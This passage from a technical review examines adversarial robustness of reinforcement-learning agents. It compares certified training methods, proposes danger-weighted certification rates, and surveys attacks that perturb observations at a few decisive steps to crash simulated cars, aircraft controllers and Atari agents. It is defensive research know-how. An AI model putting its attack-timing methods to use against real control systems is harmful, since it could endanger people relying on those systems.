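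Here $a$ is the action the agent took, $y$ is another action, and $Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)$ is the amount by which the value of $a$ exceeds that of $y$, or 0 if it doesn't. The bars now stand for lower and upper bounds on the network's output, not for worst-attack values. For the car behind the truck, suppose each bound is 10 points from the estimated value, so that moving left scores between 21 and 41.

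| Other action | Estimated value | Gap to moving left | Overlap plus margin | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 30 | 1 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Do nothing | 12 | 19 | 10.5 | 199.5 |
| Move right | 9 | 22 | 9.0 | 198.0 |
| Speed up | 4 | 27 | 6.5 | 175.5 |

Slowing down has by far the largest overlap but contributes only about 3 percent of the total penalty. Oikarinen and colleagues chose this weighting because switching between equally good actions is not a problem. Separating moving left from slowing down lowers the penalty only slightly, so training can leave this state uncertified while ruling out the dangerous actions.

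In the same state, by contrast, SA-DQN's penalty depends only on the most threatening alternative, which here is slowing down. SA-DQN also requires the same fixed lead in every state, which Oikarinen and colleagues give as 1. If the true values differ by less than 1, the network can meet the requirement only by raising the higher value or lowering the other.

RADIAL should therefore leave more uncertified states at near-ties than SA-DQN does. The Pong results fit this, since RADIAL-DQN has a lower certification rate than SA-DQN but the same perfect score. Confirming it would require the action gaps at RADIAL's uncertified states, which neither paper reports.

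RADIAL's margin, usually half the gap, also affects the outcome. Oikarinen and colleagues didn't get the robustness they wanted with no margin. When they set it to three quarters of the gap, the BankHeist agent scored only 896 at every budget they tried, compared with a clean score of 1,349.5 at the usual margin.

WocaR-RL, the training method of Liang and colleagues, puts the weight on whole states. It measures a state's importance by the difference between its best and worst actions,

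$$w(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a),$$

and multiplies this weight by the largest change that an observation error can cause in the policy's output.

For the car behind the truck, WocaR-RL assigns a weight of 27 even to a change from moving left to slowing down, while RADIAL gives that change a weight of 1. At the obstacle, when a car exactly on the center line has one last chance to turn, left and right both score 1 and straight ahead scores 0. RADIAL therefore gives no weight to confusing left with right, whereas WocaR-RL gives the state its full weight. WocaR-RL thus puts more weight on states like this, where repeated changes lead to a crash, although a policy without memory can't remove the tie.

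Liang and colleagues found that the most important state in a sample from Pong had the ball close to the agent's paddle. Wu and colleagues found their largest certified radii at the same stage of the game. Importance weighting on Pong therefore concentrates on states that are already among the easiest to certify. It should make more difference in tasks where important states have small radii.

The evidence that importance weighting helps comes from rewards. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, WocaR-RL did worse under attack without the weight, especially against trained adversaries. Adding the weight to the robust training method of Zhang and colleagues also improved the results. On all four Atari games tested, WocaR-DQN had the highest reward of three robust agents under a trained adversary with a budget of 3/255, though it doesn't have the highest published certification rate on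 any of them. The Atari rewards don't isolate the effect of the weighting, because WocaR-RL also trains the agent to choose actions with high worst-attack values.

Both methods judge importance by the agent's own Q-values, which is a weakness because those values can be wrong. If the network mistakenly gives speeding up a value of 30 instead of 4, RADIAL's weight for that action falls from 27 to 1. Training then gives the least protection in states where the network overestimates the value of a dangerous action.

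Such estimates can be biased. Oikarinen and colleagues compared SA-DQN's Q-values on a Freeway episode with the discounted reward it earned afterward, and the Q-values were consistently too high. The gaps between actions could still be right, because adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves them unchanged. But giving one action a fixed lead over the others can artificially widen a gap and make an unimportant choice look important. In a simulator, one can check the gaps by resetting to the same state, trying each action, and comparing the returns that follow.

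### Two rates that take danger into account

The same distinctions could improve how researchers report certificates. The two measures below are proposals. RADIAL and WocaR-RL use similar weights in training, but no published study appears to report either measure as a certification rate.

A *gap-weighted rate* counts how much value the adversary can take away at each visited state. Let $\ell_i$ be the gap between the agent's usual action and the worst action the adversary can cause at state $s_i$, and let $m_i$ be the gap between the usual action and the worst of all actions:

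$$\ell_i = Q(s_i,\pi(s_i)) - \min_{a \in A_\varepsilon(s_i)} Q(s_i,a), \qquad m_i = Q(s_i,\pi(s_i)) - \min_a Q(s_i,a).$$

The rate is then

$$\rho_{\text{gap}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \ell_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

It is 1 if the adversary can cause only exact ties, and 0 if it can cause the worst action everywhere. A certified state has $\ell_i = 0$.

A *hazard-conditioned rate* counts only states close to failure. Let $h(s)$ be the smallest number of steps in which some sequence of actions leads from $s$ to failure. For a chosen distance $d$,

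$$\rho_{\le d} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[h(s_i) \le d]\; c_\varepsilon(s_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[h(s_i) \le d]}.$$

A search in the simulator can find $h$ without using the agent's Q-values, so a network that underestimates danger can't distort $h$. The search should allow every action, so that the definition of a dangerous state is the same for every agent.

Suppose a drive has 30 states on the open road, where the worst action loses 5 points, and 10 behind the truck, where it loses 27 points and a crash is at most three steps away. Two agents each have four uncertified states. The first agent's are all on the open road, where the adversary can make it lose 1 point per state. The second agent's are all behind the truck, where the adversary can make it take the worst action.

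| Measure | Uncertified on the open road | Uncertified behind the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Certification rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gap-weighted rate | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Rate within three steps of failure | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Both new measures separate the two agents, but they can still miss a danger that builds up over several steps. In the simplified obstacle example, no single mistake on the clean run causes a crash, so every ordinary gap is 0 and the gap-weighted rate is undefined. If worst-attack values replace $Q$, two states have a gap of 1. The adversary can exploit one of them, so the rate is 0.5.

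The hazard-conditioned rate has a similar problem, because the clean car never comes within three steps of a crash. On the attacked run, the last three states before the obstacle are all uncertified, so the rate is 0.

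## Attacks confined to a few steps

A record of certificates shows where an adversary might change the agent's action, but not whether the change would make the episode fail. To test that, researchers disturb the agent's observation only at chosen steps and see how the episode ends. The best-known experiments, from 2017 to 2020, used agents with no protection against attacks.

### Attacking when the agent has a strong preference

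Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked only at steps where the agent strongly preferred one action to another. For an agent that outputs action probabilities, they measured the preference as

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a|s) - \min_a \pi(a|s)$$

and attacked whenever $c(s)$ reached a threshold $\beta$. For a DQN, they first turned the Q-values into probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. The car behind the truck, with values of 31, 30, 12, 9 and 4, has a preference of 0.73. On an open road where the best action is worth 31 and the other four 30.5, the preference is 0.11, so a threshold of 0.5 would select only the state behind the truck.

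At each selected step, the attack adds an error of up to 0.007 per pixel (about 1.8/255), chosen to make the agent take its least preferred action. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25 percent of the steps lowered the reward as much as attacking all of them. In a Pong example, an error at step 84, when the ball is close to the paddle, makes the agent miss, while an error at step 25, when the ball is far away, does not lower the reward.

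An agent certified only in the 75 percent of states that this attack skips could lose as much reward as an agent with no certified states. However, Lin and colleagues didn't test attacking a random 25 percent of steps, so their result doesn't show how much the choice of moments contributes to the loss.

Their second attack steers the agent toward a chosen state. The adversary predicts future frames, plans a sequence of actions that leads to the target, makes the agent take the first action, and then plans again. The targets were states the agent would reach by acting randomly for a number of steps. In three of the five games, the attack reached targets up to 40 steps away more than 70 percent of the time. So an adversary can sometimes choose where an agent ends up after leaving its clean path.

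### One or two decisive steps

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose moments by predicting the damage. Their *critical point attack* uses a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At each step $t$, it considers every sequence of $N$ wrong actions and predicts the state $M$ steps ahead, both with the attack ($s'_{t+M}$) and without it ($s_{t+M}$). It attacks if

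$$|T(s'_{t+M}) - T(s_{t+M})| > \Delta,$$

where $T$ measures danger and $\Delta$ is a threshold. In the racing simulator TORCS, $T$ is the car's distance from the middle of the road.

They also trained a second agent, the *antagonist*, which needs no definition of danger. Its reward is the negative of the victim's, and it learns when to attack and which wrong action to cause.

| Task | Critical point attack | Antagonist | Rule of Lin and colleagues |
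|---|---|---|---|
| TORCS | 1 step | Not reported | About 80 steps |
| Pong | 2 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
| Breakout | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps |

On four simulated robots, the antagonist needed between one step (Hopper) and five (HalfCheetah) to reduce the reward significantly.

A TORCS drive lasts about 400 steps, so a car that is certified at every step except the decisive one could still crash with a certification rate of 0.9975.

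The comparison on TORCS also shows a weakness in choosing when to attack by how strongly the agent prefers one action over others. Lin and colleagues' rule tended to attack on a straight stretch of road, where the agent had a strong preference but a mistake was not critical. The critical point attack favored steps near a corner, where the car was less stable.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary can cause any action it chooses, and they set no explicit limit on the size of the error. Their results show at which steps a changed action matters, but not whether an error within a fixed budget could change the action at those steps.

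### Equal numbers of attacks at different times

A fair test of attack timing keeps the number of attacks the same. Kos and Song (2017) came close to this in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, using an A3C agent on Pong. They attacked only when the agent's estimate of its future return was above 1.4, which usually means that it is about to score. This took about 120 attacks per episode and was much more effective than attacking every tenth frame, which took about 125.

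The two schedules also space the attacks differently. Attacking every tenth frame leaves nine clean frames in which the agent can correct its mistake, whereas frames with a high estimated return probably come in runs. The advantage of attacking high-return frames may therefore come partly from attacking several frames in a row. In another test, Kos and Song computed a new error every tenth frame but kept applying it to the frames in between. This worked as well as computing a new error for every frame, which suggests that disturbing the agent continuously matters a great deal.

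*ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment, includes three schedules that each attack half the frames. The table gives the results for one of its agents, R2-Dreamer, on four control tasks. Each score is an average over five kinds of attack and budgets from 0 to 0.12, and the highest possible score is 1.

| Frames attacked | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.52 |
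| First half of the episode | 0.71 |
| Every second frame | 0.74 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.78 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.93 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.95 |

Among the three schedules with equal numbers of attacks, timing changes the score by at most 0.07. Attacking every fourth frame instead of every second changes it by 0.19. None of these schedules is based on how dangerous each moment is, so a better choice of frames could matter more.

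*ARB4WM* attributes the greater harm from early attacks to the agents' memory, which can carry an error forward after the attack stops. A simpler cause may also contribute. Reward accumulates over the whole episode, so an agent that falls over early has more reward left to lose, whether or not it has memory.

Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, report the largest effect of timing in recent work. They attacked simulated cars by replacing one sensor reading with the reading from ten steps earlier. An adversary trained with reinforcement learning chose when to attack and whether to delay the camera image or the numerical data, such as speed. Each attack could use at most 30 steps in a drive of up to 50.

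| Attack on a PPO driver | Drives with a collision | Average attacks per drive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 0 |
| Random times, one random input | 4.0% | 29.5 |
| Random times, both inputs | 12.0% | 28.9 |
| Learned times and choice of input | 35.6% | 24.2 |

The learned adversary differs in its choice of input as well as its timing. Its lower number of attacks may be partly due to its success, since a collision ends the drive. The attack also isn't confined to a few steps. Certificates for bounded errors would not cover it, because a delayed image can differ from the current one by more than any small error bound allows.

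### The least noise that causes a failure

The experiments so far depend on how good the attack is. Krish and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Observation Noise Robustness for Neural Network Control Systems*, instead searched for the smallest error that can bring a controller to an unsafe state. For a given starting state and number of steps, they compute

$$\Delta^* = \min_{\text{unsafe runs}}\ \max_t \|\delta_t\|_\infty,$$

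where $\delta_t$ is the error at step $t$, scaled by the range of each measured quantity. No attack with a budget below $\Delta^*$ can cause a failure from that start within that number of steps.

At each state, a neural network verifier called nnenum checks whether any observation error up to a given size can make the network choose a particular action. If one can, nnenum returns the altered observation. Repeating the check with larger and smaller limits locates the smallest such error to within 0.01 percent of the range. Doing this for every action gives the smallest error needed to reach each possible next state.

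The search builds a tree of these states and always continues from the one that requires the least noise. The noise a path requires is the largest amount needed at any single step, so later steps that need less don't increase it. The first unsafe state the search reaches gives $\Delta^*$, because the search has already explored every path that requires less noise. CROP-LoRE also explores actions in order of the budget they require, but it looks for the lowest return at each budget instead of stopping at the first failure.

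Krish and colleagues tested controllers for four tasks. In ACAS Xu, one aircraft avoids another, and in Dubins Rejoin, an aircraft flies in formation with a leader. The other two tasks are Cart Pole and Lunar Lander.

| System | Least noise found, as share of range | Approximate size | Steps that needed noise in most failing runs | Where the largest error tended to occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.6% | 385 feet and 2.3 degrees | Over 75% | Near the collision |
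| Dubins Rejoin | 7.2% | 59 to 72 feet | Over 75% | Often at the start |
| Cart Pole | 1.6% | 0.8 degrees of pole angle | Under 50% | Near the failure |
| Lunar Lander | 0.1% | 0.01 units of height | Under 50% | Often at the start |

(The Cart Pole angle follows from the range that Krish and colleagues list. Their own conversion is ten times larger.)

The paper's conclusion mentions failures with noise under 1 percent, but the table shows this for only two of the four systems. The Lunar Lander figure also comes from a difficult start, because the craft begins at a horizontal position of 0.45 and landing beyond 0.5 counts as a failure. For Cart Pole, the search covered 15 steps, and a longer run might fail with less noise.

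In ACAS Xu, an error in the bearing to the other aircraft can cause a collision at 1.4 percent of the bearing's range, while an error in the distance alone has to exceed 10 percent of the distance's range.

None of the failing runs found by Krish and colleagues had noise at only one step, whereas attacks on a single step caused crashes in TORCS. The results are compatible because Krish and colleagues' search minimizes the largest noise needed at any step, while the TORCS search minimizes the number of steps attacked. Suppose the pole would fall after either one wrong action that requires 3 percent noise or six wrong actions that require at most 1.6 percent each. Krish and colleagues' search would return the six actions, while an adversary trying to attack as few steps as possible would choose the single action.

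Timed attacks can make an agent seem much more tolerant of noise than it is. On Cart Pole starts where a 1.6 percent error is enough to make the agent fail, the critical point attack first succeeded at 13.2 percent and the preference rule at 14.7 percent. Both attacked about 8 of the 15 steps, whereas the tree search found failures with as few as 6. A 2021 attack by Zhang, Chen, Boning and Hsieh trains a second agent to choose the errors. It first succeeded at 1.65 percent but disturbed every step.

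The exact search requires a finite list of actions and a tree small enough to explore. To use it on Dubins Rejoin, Krish and colleagues had to limit the aircraft to 16 combinations of rudder and throttle. When they applied the resulting errors to the original controller with continuous actions, the two aircraft came close but never collided.

### Decisive steps and uncertified steps

These experiments support the concern that an average over all steps can hide the few that decide an episode, but they don't show that uncertified steps are the decisive ones. The standard DQN and A3C agents in the published Atari tables have certification rates of zero. If the agents in the early attacks were similar, the attacked and skipped steps were all uncertified. The attacked steps were decisive because mistakes there did more harm than mistakes elsewhere.

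The preference rule might select the wrong steps on an agent with many certified states, because strongly preferred actions are usually easier to certify. On Pong, Lin and colleagues' attack works when the ball is close to the paddle, which is also when Wu and colleagues' agents had their largest certified radii. An attack limited to those moments could fail against such an agent even if the agent was still vulnerable at less obvious moments.

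Two recent attacks still select steps by value, and neither selection rule uses certificates. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses WocaR-RL's importance weight, the gap in value between the best and worst actions. When limited to 25 percent of steps, its adversary attacks if the current weight is in the top quarter of those seen so far and the adversary hasn't used up its share of attacks. Unlike the early studies, the paper tests agents with defenses. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) predicts the total loss of Q-value over an initial attack and several follow-up steps, and is more likely to start where that loss is largest.

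In the least-noise runs, by contrast, every step that needed noise is uncertified at that noise level, because the search found an error that changes the action there. But this is true of any successful attack, and it doesn't show whether uncertified steps near hazards matter more than those elsewhere.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would attack the same agent from the same starting states in two groups of runs. In one group, the adversary could change the action only at uncertified states within, say, three steps of a possible failure, and in the other, only at uncertified states farther away. Both groups would have the same number of changed actions, and researchers would compare how many episodes fail. No published study appears to do this. The closest are the comparisons in Kos and Song, *ARB4WM*, and Xiong and Chang, which roughly match the number of attacks but don't use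 certificates.

The test also needs a third group in which the adversary can act at any uncertified state. In the simplified obstacle example, an adversary limited to the first seven steps or to the last three can't cause a crash, but one acting in both periods can. With only the first two groups, a researcher would wrongly conclude that neither kind of state matters.

Researchers would have to run the verifier, preferably a complete one, and compute the distance to failure on the attacked episode instead of the clean run. They could check the software by attacking only certified states, which should leave every episode unchanged.

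In large games, computing the distance to failure may take too long. As a substitute, *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) defines a state as critical if acting randomly there does much worse than acting optimally. In its Pong examples, a state is not critical while the paddle has plenty of time to reach the ball. This definition usually relies on the agent's own value estimates, which may be wrong. *RICE* (2024) instead uses StateMask, a method that works from the final reward. StateMask trains a second network to replace the agent's actions with random ones at steps where this doesn't change the reward, and counts the remaining steps as important.

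The experiment would need only about 200 starts per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 20 and 10 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Cart Pole would be a practical first test, because Krish and colleagues' method already computes the least noise needed for each action and identifies the unsafe states.
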